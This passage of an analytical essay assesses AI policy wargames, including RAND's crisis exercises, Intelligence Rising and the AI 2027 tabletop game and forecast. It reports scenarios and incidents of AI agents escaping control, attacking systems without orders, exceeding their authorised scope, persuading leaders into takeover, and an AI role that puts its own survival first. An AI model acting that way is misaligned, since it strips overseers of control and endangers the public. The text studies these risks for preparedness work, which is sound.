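The players' refusal to wait may not show how real companies would behave. The players were unusually worried about AI, so one could argue that ordinary executives certainly wouldn't wait either. But they were playing executives as they imagined them. Someone who thinks the head of an AI company would put winning first will play the part that way, whatever she would do in the job herself. On that reading, the 43 games show that people who know the field expect companies not to wait. Running the game with actual executives could separate the two readings. The four games at AI companies were a chance to look for a difference, but the paper doesn't compare them with the rest.

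### The patterns beside the events of 2025 and 2026

The study predates the events of 2025 and 2026, so those events may help check the patterns it found. The most relevant are cases where companies held back. In July 2026, OpenAI found that its own AI agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It later paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In September it announced a broader pause, which the Associated Press covered in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (2026). It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a new model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).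 Anthropic, a rival developer, stopped external tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

The finding that no team waited is about the last step of the game, when a team holds a system that could settle the whole contest. The events of 2026 don't contradict it, because they look more like the early pauses, which the authors thought less realistic. The facilitators may have underestimated how willing companies are to stop for a few weeks after something has gone wrong. Nobody has yet seen whether a company would stop for a year while a rival caught up.

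The incident behind the first pause also has no counterpart in the study. In all its examples of hacking, a government or a company orders the attack. None of the 25 trends describes a company's AI attacking another company without orders.

The game left out companies like OpenAI and Anthropic. Its company teams were giants such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Tencent, and start-ups appeared only as outside shocks. The authors concede that smaller firms went on to lead much of the field. They had chosen Microsoft mainly because it had invested in OpenAI, and they assumed the partnership would last. They defend having so few teams by noting that in the early free-form games, actors without advanced AI or direct authority over it rarely changed the outcome. That is a fair reason to leave out campaigners and small states, but not start-ups at the frontier, which do have advanced AI. The designers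 seem to have accepted this, since by 2025 the company teams could include OpenAI and the Chinese start-up DeepSeek, according to Axios.

New laws only partly fit the picture of slow and reactive governments. In July 2026 the European Union postponed its requirements for high-risk AI to December 2027 and August 2028, and banned AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from December 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). A government team in the game might also have acted on a harm that products had already caused and delayed the broader rules. New York's RAISE Act is a partial exception because it applies to developers of the most advanced models. It takes effect in January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

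Cooperation between the United States and China is the hardest pattern to compare with real events. In September 2026, after a summit between the two presidents, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on advanced AI, as Axios described in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The next exchange was due by November, but a dialogue is far short of a treaty with inspections. In the games, agreements did well when players started building trust early and badly when talks started in the closing minutes. Nobody knows how close the real world is to the equivalent of those closing minutes.

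Gruetzemacher himself has compared one finding from the games with real events. Players found that a change of party in the White House, particularly from Democrat to Republican, upset earlier agreements. In March 2025, two months after such a change, he told Axios that races are "very sensitive to changes of power in the United States" and that this was exactly what was happening. He could be right about the politics, but he and his co-authors had also noticed that even American players were bad at switching between a Democratic and a Republican president. If players exaggerate how differently a new president would act, they will also exaggerate the disruption to earlier agreements.

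These comparisons are loose because the authors gave no dates or probabilities and didn't define what would count as a government being "reactive". With 25 trends to choose from and two eventful years, almost anyone could find several matches and several misses. Some matches would also mean little, since the authors say international relations experts would expect many of the trends without playing the game. A pattern's frequency in the games can't be treated as its probability either, because the designers set a faster pace than they thought most likely and the facilitators shaped what happened.

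Of the 43 games, 27 took place before ChatGPT came out, so those players can't have been copying the AI race that followed. But the facilitators identified and named the patterns after that race had begun, when they already knew which of their memories looked important. A fair test would have needed a 2024 forecast such as "there is a 20 per cent chance that a leading AI company will publicly shelve a finished model over safety before the end of 2026". The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra would probably have resolved that question as yes, giving the forecaster a Brier score of 0.64.

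## RAND's exercises for a simulated National Security Council

In RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises, players have two hours to advise the president on a crisis that has already begun, whereas a government team in Intelligence Rising has ten years or more of game time to prepare for advanced AI.

The players form a Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group of the US National Security Council that advises the president in emergencies. RAND runs the sessions on its Infinite Potential platform. It had held 52 sessions using nine scenarios by the time its first report on them came out in October 2025, according to Rich Girven of RAND. It has now held hundreds, according to its page *"Day After" AGI Games*.

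Girven describes the goal as "not prediction but preparedness". He wants to learn which decisions, capabilities and plans a government might need on the way to AGI. He also writes that the sessions can help agencies "stress-test assumptions" and notice what they have overlooked, which is a stronger claim and needs stronger evidence.

### How a session works

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. Ten to sixteen players take part without preparation. Each scenario is set 12 to 18 months in the future, and unless told otherwise, players assume that politics, technology and the country's vulnerabilities are much as they are today. Each scenario combines an immediate crisis with a sign of a larger change in AI.

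An expert briefs the players and answers their questions. The facilitator, playing the National Security Advisor, asks them what the events mean for American security. They then debate courses of action that their fictional staffs have drawn up and recommend one to the president. In the second turn, the situation changes, usually for the worse, and they repeat these steps. At the end, the facilitator asks them to reconsider the advice they gave in the first turn. Some groups also "backcast", working backwards from the crisis to what might have prevented it.

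The role-play is light, so someone playing the Treasury Secretary speaks for the Treasury's interests but doesn't imitate any real Treasury Secretary. All the players are on the same side, so the sessions aren't wargames, although RAND often calls them games. The designers write both turns in advance, including China's actions.

The players were closer to real decision-makers than those in Intelligence Rising, many of whom were students. In four runs of the Robot Insurgency scenario, 17 of the 50 players were current or former US officials. Seven of those were "principals", the most senior group, which included former deputy secretaries. RAND also invited serving officials from the Pentagon, the State Department, the Treasury, the Commerce Department and the intelligence agencies. The other 33 players were analysts from RAND and other research organisations. The number of officials ranged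 from one of twelve players in the third run to all eleven in the fourth.

A notetaker records the "key issues" on which the group's advice depends, the capabilities it wishes the government had, and the "playbooks", or ready-made plans, that it wishes someone had written. The notetaker also records needs that participants imply but don't state. RAND analysts who watched the sessions then compare the notes from several runs and write up the results.

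This procedure almost guarantees that the exercises will find missing plans, because notetakers are listening for them. Most of RAND's reports call for playbooks, but this is weak evidence that playbooks are what the government most needs.

### Cyber Surprise

RAND ran the Cyber Surprise scenario six times in 2025. The scenario, described in the newsletter article *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, begins when US intelligence learns that China has built an AI system called LING MAO. The system automates software engineering, including finding and repairing security flaws. American spies have long relied on such flaws to get into Chinese networks. LING MAO repairs them at unprecedented speed, and the Americans start to lose their access.

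Over the following week, cyberattacks hit American manufacturers, banks and telecommunications companies. Taiwan suffers crippling disruption just before a major typhoon, which threatens its chip production and communications. The evidence points towards Beijing but isn't conclusive. The Chinese state may have ordered the attacks, its AI may have escaped its operators' control, or somebody else may be exploiting the confusion.

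Many players wanted to escalate by sabotaging LING MAO or using the remaining access before it disappeared, and some raised the possibility of stealing the model. Several described the choice as "use-it-or-lose-it". They feared a lasting shift in the balance of power and thought preventing it might justify the risk of retaliation. Yet they had no reliable intelligence about what LING MAO could do, or even how far comparable American models had progressed.

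Even a level-headed player can reach this position. Suppose she scores a successful strike on LING MAO at +10 if China launched the attacks and −20 if it didn't, and scores holding back at 0. If she is 80 per cent sure that China is responsible, striking today is worth 4 on average (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20). If she waits a week and investigators identify the attacker, she will strike only if China is guilty, which is worth 8 on average (0.8 × 10) provided the access still works. But if the access has only a one-in-five chance of lasting the week, waiting is worth 1.6, which is less than striking today.

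With these invented numbers, she should therefore wait if the access has more than a 50 per cent chance of lasting and strike now if the chance is lower, even though her evidence about the attacker is the same in both cases.

The pressure to escalate therefore depends partly on how fast the designers let LING MAO repair flaws. Asking what officials would do under that pressure is reasonable, but six sessions that all include it can't show how likely officials are to escalate in AI crises generally. Running the same attacks with slower repairs would help separate the effect of losing access from the players' general attitude to China. The players' tolerance for doubt is more informative because, although the designers made the attacker's identity uncertain, the players decided how much uncertainty they could accept before recommending a strike.

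RAND vice president Jim Mitre had already raised concerns about this kind of shift in March 2025, when he asked a Senate subcommittee to imagine an AI company announcing a model equivalent to a million top programmers. Mitre (2025) wrote in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* that such a model could significantly disrupt the balance between attack and defence in cyberspace. Cyber Surprise starts from a similar disruption, with the system in Chinese hands. Because the players' alarm was a reaction to RAND's premise, it is not independent evidence for that premise.

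### Robot Insurgency

Robot Insurgency also begins with an attack by an unknown party, which has hacked self-driving cars, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power supplies. The attack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and reports of similar attacks are coming in from around the world. In the second turn, a week later, the players learn that AI agents (programs that act without a person directing each step) carried out the attack. Nobody controls the agents, which are spreading through the world's digital systems and have begun to take over factories. They don't communicate, and their goals are unknown.

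In the first turn, all four groups argued about who was responsible for the attack, because each answer called for a different policy towards China. If China was responsible, players considered the attack an act of war and wanted to get ahead of any Chinese move in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, players wanted China in an international coalition. If a rogue AI was responsible, players needed China's help immediately to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China and seek its close cooperation in the same week, so a group that acted on the wrong guess in the first turn could have lost the Chinese help it needed in the second.

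A rogue AI was among the suspects from the start, so the second turn wasn't a complete surprise. But the players' usual tools depend on roughly understanding an opponent's aims, which they could no longer do. They asked for a way to communicate with the agents and an analysis of their psychology. All four groups also wanted to attack the agents but didn't know how. Their ideas ranged from isolating a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics.

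Every group also wanted to shut down vulnerable systems but questioned whether the government could do it. The players didn't know which systems were most at risk, so they relied on the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical infrastructure sectors. Any shutdown would need the cooperation of the companies, some of them abroad, that make and run the machines. One group pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the communications networks that everyone would use to coordinate the shutdown.

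This is the most useful result from Robot Insurgency because someone can check, without playing the game, whether the government knows where these machines are, has the legal power to stop them and has a working way to do so. The shortage of ships in the British game of 1905 could also be checked without playing. But Smith and colleagues report only what the players thought of the government's abilities, and it would take an audit to establish whether the players were right.

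Two groups discussed what ordinary people should do, and neither reached a consensus. Some players wanted civilians to help by destroying potentially dangerous machines, as a form of civil defence. Others replied that vigilantes would wreck equipment the country needed to end the crisis. The script influenced disagreements like this one less than it influenced the demand for faster attribution, because the designers hadn't hidden an answer from the players.

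### Two Moonshots

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of an exercise about a crisis that involves no attack. In the first turn, US intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American AI company says it has passed a performance threshold that it regards as AGI, and asks for direct government support.

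Players couldn't easily tell whether either claim was credible, so their advice depended heavily on what they already believed. Those who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted an aggressive response, too fast for the government's normal procedures, and were more willing to consider measures that could destabilise relations with China. Players who were more worried about AI's threat to humanity would give up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with China.

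Participants even disagreed about how much time they had, because they meant different things by AGI. Someone who pictures a system that rapidly improves itself may think the government has days, while someone who pictures a very capable office worker may think it has years. A similar question underlies the gradual-progress assumption, and the Two Moonshots scenario raises it most directly.

Two Moonshots is good at getting players to notice that their advice depends on whether they believe the winner of the race will stay ahead for good, but it doesn't test that belief. Both turns are about claims, and the session ends before the players see what the new system does or whether being first matters. Players who disagree about whether the lead would last can therefore all leave with their beliefs unchanged.

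### Findings that recur and findings in the script

In 2026 RAND began to publish reports that combine several scenarios. One report, on loss of control, covers 26 games held between June 2025 and February 2026. According to RAND, these games used five scenarios: Cyber Surprise, Remote Control, Business and Civil Society, European Energy, and Geopolitics of Energy on the Korean Peninsula. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* also covers 26 games, held between April 2025 and May 2026. The two sets probably overlap, since both include Business and Civil Society, so adding them together would overstate the amount of evidence.

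Players in the economic games also disagreed about how quickly to adopt AI. In nearly every game, they warned that AGI could displace workers faster than retraining schemes and unemployment systems could respond. They also thought that adopting AI quickly to keep up with China could worsen unrest at home, while slowing down could mean losing ground abroad, and they found no easy way to avoid both risks.

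RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* reports on seven sessions between June 2025 and April 2026. The players were former federal officials, law students, academics and RAND researchers. In the scenario, China runs an influence campaign that exploits Americans' anger about AI taking jobs and their fears about its safety. Physical attacks on AI infrastructure follow. Players struggled to distinguish protest from foreign influence, hacking and sabotage quickly enough to respond. They feared that the usual diplomatic, economic and cyber responses would be inadequate, and saw serious gaps in communication between federal and state officials.

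The players also concluded that the Chinese messages worked because the audience already distrusted the government and AI companies, rather than because the messages were convincing. No real audience took part, and the designers had written the public's grievances into the story. The conclusion may well be right, but it is the players' opinion about American society, and the games can't confirm it.

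The script's influence is easiest to see in the ten exercises that Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) describe in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*. The 119 participants faced a pandemic after the accidental release of an AI-generated virus. Their highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. People who have just spent two hours on a pandemic will naturally ask for that, so the result doesn't show that they rank it above, say, protecting the power grid.

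The table compares some of the main findings and recommendations with what the designers put in the scenarios.

| Finding or recommendation | Where it appears | What the designers supplied |
|---|---|---|
| The government needs its own ability to assess AI systems | Two Moonshots, Robot Insurgency, the economic games | Untested claims in Two Moonshots, unknown agents in Robot Insurgency |
| The government needs arrangements with AI companies before a crisis | Two Moonshots, Robot Insurgency, Societal Warfare, the economic games | A company's request for help in Two Moonshots, but no such request in Robot Insurgency |
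| Identifying the attacker is slow or difficult | Cyber Surprise, Robot Insurgency, Societal Warfare | An unclear attacker or a mixture of threats in all three |
| Biological surveillance comes first | Viral Uplift | A pandemic |
| AI outpaces governance | All of them | The premise of the series |

The findings in the first two rows are the strongest because players reached similar conclusions in different crises. However, the players may have held those views before the exercises. In March 2025, Senator Mike Rounds was already saying that the Pentagon needed capable partners outside government to keep up with AI, according to The Washington Times (2025). RAND chose many of its players because they knew AI policy, so they had probably already heard the argument.

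Three exercises in Europe offer somewhat better evidence because observers could see what serving officials did as well as what they recommended. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, had 15 to 20 senior officials in each of Germany, the Netherlands and France act as a fictional cabinet. In the scenario, criminals were carrying out cyberattacks with FlowGPT, an AI model whose developer the officials' own government had funded. The officials had no agreed threshold for a national crisis, so they spent time debating whether they were in one instead of responding, a delay that observers could measure.

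In the second turn, a competitor's equally capable model appeared with few safeguards. It was open-weight, so anyone could download and run it, and the officials could no longer control the risk by pressuring the company they had funded. Controlling one developer works only while that developer has the dangerous capability largely to itself, an assumption that failed once the competitor's model appeared. Every group got the same second turn, so the exercise exposed this weakness but did not show how soon a real competitor would catch up.

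### One crisis or a run of years

RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the European Games*, which covers 17 games, describes every game on the platform as set in a future in which advances in AGI outpace governance. The crisis exercises therefore begin after the assumption of gradual progress has failed. Smith and colleagues explain this starting point by arguing that AGI's effects are so large and uncertain that the US government will probably develop policy in response to crises rather than mainly in advance.

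This argument is plausible, but RAND made it before the games, and the crisis games can't test it. An official who expects AI to advance slowly can learn a lot from Robot Insurgency and still reasonably keep that view, just as a fire drill is worth holding even though it can't show how often buildings catch fire.

The crisis games test a narrower belief, that the government's present tools would be enough to handle a crisis once it had started. Players in Robot Insurgency could have supported that belief by finding existing powers and plans adequate, but many concluded that current capabilities weren't enough.

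RAND's game Tsunami covers a longer period. It follows national leaders through the development of AGI and its deployment in their societies, while they also deal with economic, military and cultural problems (RAND, *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami*, 2025). RAND designed it to explore how AGI might change relations between states. It is better suited to testing the gradual-progress assumption because it includes the time before AGI arrives, when governments might still prepare.

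In Robot Insurgency, a crisis meeting, players found that there was no off-switch for robots and drones and asked for one. In a game that spans years, a government team could propose the switch in the first year, meet opposition from manufacturers, turn its attention to an election, and have the switch half finished when the attack comes in the fourth year. An observer could record whether it was ready in time. Almost everyone in a crisis meeting will agree that the switch should already exist, but the longer game makes players face the competing demands that may explain why nobody built it.

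A long game also has disadvantages. It gives the adjudicators' opinions more influence and, like Intelligence Rising, can test whether governments would respond in time only at the pace the designers chose. It is harder to repeat than a two-hour crisis, which RAND can run ten times with different people.

### What the runs can support

RAND has made good use of that advantage, but it has run one scenario only four times and another only six. Smith and colleagues also made small changes to Robot Insurgency between runs to sharpen the discussion, so the four groups didn't face exactly the same exercise. They say more runs are needed before judging which policies are best.

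RAND's recommendations currently come from the opinions of people who all took part in the simulated crisis, as interpreted by the analysts who watched them. More runs of the same kind would not provide a comparison group, but RAND could create one by giving the same written scenario to similar people and asking each of them for a memo to the president. If the memo writers asked for the same capabilities and plans as the players, the role-play would have added little to the recommendations, though the players might still have gained useful practice.

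Girven writes that the games reveal how the quality of decisions changes as technology speeds up. Showing this would require measuring decision quality and running the game at different speeds, and RAND did neither in Robot Insurgency. RAND could more easily find out whether players change their minds, because the facilitator already asks them to reconsider their first advice. It would only need to have each player write down a recommendation before and after the second turn.

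Smith and colleagues do plan a more useful kind of repetition, in which players of Robot Insurgency may be able to identify the attacker quickly or may find that the government has already invested in protecting infrastructure. RAND could then compare their advice with that of the first four groups. If players who could identify the attacker quickly no longer considered mobilising against China when an AI was responsible, that would be decent evidence that the capability helps. It would not show whether a government would develop that capability before needing it.

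## The AI Futures Project: role-play used to write a forecast

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small American non-profit, published *AI 2027*, a story told mostly month by month in which AI surpasses people at every task by the end of 2027. It is meant as a forecast, with the stated goal of "predictive accuracy". Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work on scenario planning at OpenAI, wrote it with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote their text to make it more engaging.

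Participants in Intelligence Rising and RAND's crisis games play within a given view of how AI will develop. The AI Futures Project also used what happened in its tabletop exercises to help write its forecast. The scenario's page reports approximately 25 exercises and comments from over 100 people. The project's *About Us* page puts the number of exercises at "more than a dozen", with hundreds of participants, and says the project has run over 30 in all.

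The AI Futures Project team began the story by describing the period up to mid-2025, then worked out what would follow and continued until they reached an ending. They then scrapped it and started again. The first ending they finished was a race between the United States and China. They later added a branch in which the leading company slows down, to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises.

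### Where the dates come from

*AI 2027* forecasts 2025 and 2026 mostly by extending straight lines through data on computing power, algorithms and test scores. One trend comes from METR, which measures what AI systems can do. It found that the length of coding tasks AI could handle had doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024, and every four months after that. If the trend kept speeding up, by March 2027 AI could reliably do software tasks that take a skilled person years. In the story, that is enough for a "superhuman coder", an AI that does any coding task as well as an AI company's best engineer, but much faster and more cheaply.

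From then on the pace depends on how much AI speeds up AI research. AI 2027 expresses this as a multiplier, where 1.5 means that a company makes as much progress on algorithms in one week with AI as it would in a week and a half without it. OpenBrain, the fictional company in the lead, has a multiplier of 1.5 in early 2026 and 4 in March 2027. By then it has the equivalent of 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times human speed, but the multiplier is only 4 because the parts of research other than coding become bottlenecks.

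The gradual-progress assumption depends heavily on how tight those bottlenecks are. According to *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, a post on Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, sceptics expect a shortage of computing power to hold back AI, and factories and regulations to hold back its effects on the economy. If they are right on both counts, the change will take decades. *AI 2027* rejects the first point, arguing that smarter researchers get more out of the same computers. Role-play can't settle this disagreement, because players can announce a breakthrough without actually making one.

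The authors are also much less sure of their dates after 2026. In the story, AI goes from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing everyone at everything within about a year, but they think this could plausibly happen up to five times slower or faster. That gives a range of about ten weeks to five years, and the slower end might leave a government time to respond.

The project's forecast dates have moved considerably since publication. *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the project's earlier model had, largely because the project now expected less help from AI before that point. The forecasts later moved back towards the original, and in November 2026 the project published an update titled *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*.

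The discussion of the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) mentions several kinds of evidence that would change the dates, none of it from a game: longer tasks completed by AI, studies of how much AI speeds up programmers, and revenue from AI coding tools. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) added the last two to the model.

### What the players could supply

The exercises could help with the parts of the story where somebody has to make a decision. In mid-2026, for example, China's leaders believe their spies can steal OpenBrain's best model, but perhaps only once. They would gain a little by taking the current model, but if they wait for a better one, OpenBrain may improve its security and shut them out. They wait, and steal the next model in February 2027. The American president, who had options up to nationalising OpenBrain, has settled for stricter security requirements, which come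 too late. He retaliates with cyberattacks that do little damage, and both countries move military forces around Taiwan.

Trend lines are little help with these decisions. People playing the two governments can work through them and may come up with a response the authors hadn't thought of. But the authors also drew on expert comments and their own experience of the industry, so it is hard to tell how much the exercises shaped a given passage. To measure that, someone would have to write the scenario before the games and again afterwards.

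Players' choices also affect the dates. Stealing a model speeds up China's research, and bombing a data centre slows research down. Players can show that an attack is a realistic option, but the authors still need a technical estimate of how many months it would delay research.

Even people who broadly accept the technical forecast still disagreed about behaviour after the exercises. *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025), a commentary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), predicts that events will go only slightly slower than in the scenario, but with worse security, less concern for safety, more AI agents acting outside anyone's control, and less "waking up" to what is going on.

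### How the exercise works

The exercise takes four hours and has 8 to 14 players, according to the project's description. Past players include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as well as congressional staff and journalists. Other groups can run it too. *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, from the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance, lists roles for the US government, China, the press and public, a leading AI company's management and its safety team, and the AIs themselves. Each turn lasts about 30 minutes and covers one to three months. The players try to act as their characters realistically would. The facilitator, called "Reality", plays the rest of the world, rules on contested actions and rolls dice when the outcome is uncertain.

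In the exercise, AI abilities rise on a schedule. *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, by former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler, describes a session in which they rose at the pace of *AI 2027*. A member of the project's team facilitated. Adler played the AI, which became more capable every round, including at training more powerful systems.

He first rolled dice to find out what his character wanted. The character turned out not to be evil, but it would put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity.

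Intelligence Rising also uses dice to decide whether advanced AI is safe, but the roll comes at the end. In the AI Futures Project's game it comes at the start, which gives the human players a chance to discover the AI's aims and respond, and lets the AI player act on those aims for the whole session. The designers choose the odds in both games, so a player who believes that AI companies will make advanced AI safe may see the game end in disaster without learning anything about whether they will.

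In the original version, play begins at April 2027 in the scenario, when an American company has just built a superhuman coder and China has stolen a copy. The project's members chose this moment because it was the last one they felt even close to confident about. They thought that before then, governments were unlikely to intervene significantly and companies were unlikely to have security good enough to prevent the theft. After that point, they expected major governments to consider extreme measures.

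This starting point partly determines whether governments can respond in time. A player who thinks Congress would have passed a useful law in 2026 cannot include that law, because the exercise begins later. RAND's crisis games have the same limitation, but this exercise also follows governments through the months after the first shock.

The project reports that most sessions end with superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best people at nearly everything. Sometimes governments respond so little that power passes to the leading company. Cyberattacks happen in every session, which is unsurprising because the game opens with a theft by hackers. China sometimes invades Taiwan, and a few sessions have ended in a third world war.

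Later sessions are weak evidence for the *AI 2027* scenario, which was based partly on earlier ones. The Montréal group recommends that players read *AI 2027* first, and its version of the game starts in January 2028 with an AI similar to the scenario's already built. If the player acting as president hesitates over nationalisation, they may be influenced by having recently read the scenario, in which the president also hesitates.

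### What players took from it

Adler claims in his title that the exercise changed his mind, but he already believed that nobody knows how to make AI systems behave as intended, which is the belief that the opening dice roll represents. He says the role gave him a sense of what it is like to pursue goals as a misaligned AI. Because he wrote this after playing, it is good evidence that he noticed something but weaker evidence of how much his beliefs changed.

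He also points out that he isn't a superintelligence, so his plans were probably all worse than one could devise. That should make the game too easy for the humans. Another player, who took part in two versions of the exercise, worried that the games might be too hard for the humans. In the games, AIs can take over by persuasion before they are superhuman at it, because every important person has an AI adviser. This player wasn't sure that real AIs would be as persuasive as the ones in the games.

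Role-play can't show how good an AI would be at persuasion. If an AI tells a president to trust it, the facilitator or the person playing the president has to decide whether the attempt works, and either may decide that it does because they expect a superintelligence to succeed.

The two versions this player tried come close to what Bartels calls an alternative conditions game. In one, an unusually competent and worried United States government led an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible, and the humans won easily. In the other, China was the competent and worried country, everybody else behaved as usual, and the AIs won easily.

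The player attributes this to the two countries' very different bargaining positions. If talks failed, the United States could expect to win the race, with some risk of an AI takeover, so China was glad to accept almost any deal that gave it a share of the future. When China proposed the deal, it had little to offer an American government that didn't fear a takeover. China couldn't even persuade Brazil, a trading partner, to support the deal.

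This finding is useful because it identifies whose cooperation matters most and why. But it comes from one game of each kind. Kokotajlo thought China could have played more aggressively, and the game began only about nine months before superintelligence, which left China little time to build support. An earlier start might have changed the result.

Other lessons don't depend on repeating the game. In the session with the worried China, missile strikes destroyed much of the world's stock of AI chips, which made Taiwan, the largest source of new ones, more important. If the world had 100 units of computing power and Taiwan added 5 a month, losing 80 units would raise a month of Taiwanese production from 5 per cent of the stock to 25 per cent. A planner can check that reasoning against real production figures, whatever she thinks of the rest of the story.

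One person who had played both the AI Futures exercise and a 90-minute game thought the shorter game had maybe taught about as much, though they remembered the AI Futures exercise taking six hours or more. They would have liked to trust either game to respond accurately to creative strategies, but both depended on quick rulings by a busy facilitator. This is one person's tentative impression, but it raises the possibility that players learn most of what they will learn from the premise and the first few decisions, and that a long session mainly adds more rulings.

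### Grading the forecast

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) compares the pace of actual events with the pace predicted in the first months of the scenario. For example, the scenario's leading company reaches a valuation of $500 billion in June 2025, two months after the scenario was published. OpenAI was worth $300 billion at publication and $500 billion in October, six months later, so on this measure events moved at about a third of the predicted pace.

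| Measure | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead over its nearest American rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

Across all the quantitative measures, progress ran at roughly 65 per cent of the predicted pace. The authors averaged within categories first because 7 of the 15 predictions are about computing power, and they thought a plain average, which gives 75 per cent, put too much weight on that topic. They judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on pace, but admitted that some had been easy and that one long passage about how companies train AI was already true when they published it.

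The estimate of how much AI speeds up AI research received one of the lowest marks, partly because its starting point was later corrected. In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project explained that its estimate for early 2025 had been too high because, when it wrote the scenario, it didn't know about a METR trial in which experienced programmers took longer with AI tools than without them. The real speed-up may have grown about as much as predicted, but from a lower base.

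The choice of average matters because the score feeds back into the dates. The scenario's year of rapid change starts 21 months after publication. At 65 per cent of the pace those 21 months become 32, which moves the start to late 2027, and the end moves to mid-2029. At 75 per cent, the plain average, the start would move only to about August 2027. (Lifland and Kokotajlo also expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, which pushed their adjusted dates to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.)

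These grades measure how well the authors read the trends. They provide little evidence about the value of the role-play, because the exercises were about what governments and companies would do once AI could automate research, which it couldn't do in 2025. Kokotajlo had also correctly predicted American export controls on AI chips and training runs costing $100 million in a 2021 scenario, apparently without a series of exercises behind it.

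The last row of the table does matter for the exercises, because it describes the situation the players face. A company with a six-month lead can stop for three months to run safety tests and still be first, but a company with a one-month lead can't. If the real race is as close as the grading suggests, an exercise that gives the leader a longer lead will make caution look easier than it is.

Scoring the role-play itself would require treating the players' choices as predictions. Before the games, the authors could write down the probability of a particular event, for example that the American government takes control of the leading company within six months of a superhuman coder being built. The project would then record how often this happened in the games, say six times out of ten. If such a coder is ever built, both numbers could be scored against what the government does, which would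 show whether the players had added anything to the authors' judgement.

### One path, vividly told

A detailed story can make its events seem more likely than they are, and this one has named models, monthly dates and a president who consults his advisers. The authors answer that 2027 was their modal (single most likely) year and that their medians were later. They added a note saying so to the scenario in November 2025, "to prevent misunderstandings".

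Suppose a forecaster gives the arrival of a superhuman coder a 20 per cent chance in 2027, 15 per cent in 2028, 12 per cent in 2029 and 10 per cent in 2030, with smaller chances for each year after that. The mode is 2027, but the median is 2030, when the running total passes one half. There is an 80 per cent chance that the coder arrives after 2027, the year in the story. Alexander made the same point at publication in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, writing that Kokotajlo's median had already moved to 2028 and suggesting that readers treat the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario.

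The reply is correct, but the authors are partly responsible for the confusion. They call the scenario "our best guess" in their introduction, and they describe the speed of change within 2027 as roughly their median guess. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger, had played the exercise and commented on the site before its release, yet he still described the scenario as an attempt at "a baseline or median" in *AI 2027 Dwarkesh’s Podcast with Daniel Kokotajlo and Scott*. If he could read it that way, a congressional aide who spends one afternoon in the exercise probably could too.

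The reply also doesn't cover the rest of the plot. If each of a story's ten steps has an 80 per cent chance of following from the one before, the whole story has about an 11 per cent chance of happening. Lifland accepts this. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, he recalled giving perhaps 10 or 20 per cent to the particular goals the AIs develop in the story, and said that any specific guess about such goals will be unlikely. The authors still defend writing it all down, because a concrete story exposes gaps that a vague one hides and lets others say exactly where they disagree. They offered $2,500 for good alternative scenarios.

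The AI Futures Project makes a similar case for testing policies. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (2025) argues that many proposals fail when someone tries to write a plausible story in which they help. Writing such a story is a useful test, but it lacks the live opponent that the role-play exercise provides.

### Combining a forecast with play

The best argument for combining forecasting and role-play is that each supplies what the other lacks. Forecasters can estimate how likely each pace of AI progress is, but their methods reveal little about how a cabinet will behave. Role-play can help fill that gap by showing how a cabinet might behave at a given pace, though it can't show which pace to expect.

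The AI Futures exercise uses only part of this advantage, because it normally takes only one pace from the forecast's distribution. Suppose a government wants to know whether its licensing plan would be ready in time, and organisers run the exercise at several paces. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Pace of AI progress | Forecast probability | Chance the plan is ready in time |
|---|---|---|
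| As fast as *AI 2027* | 20% | 5% |
| Several times slower | 50% | 30% |
| Gradual, over decades | 30% | 80% |

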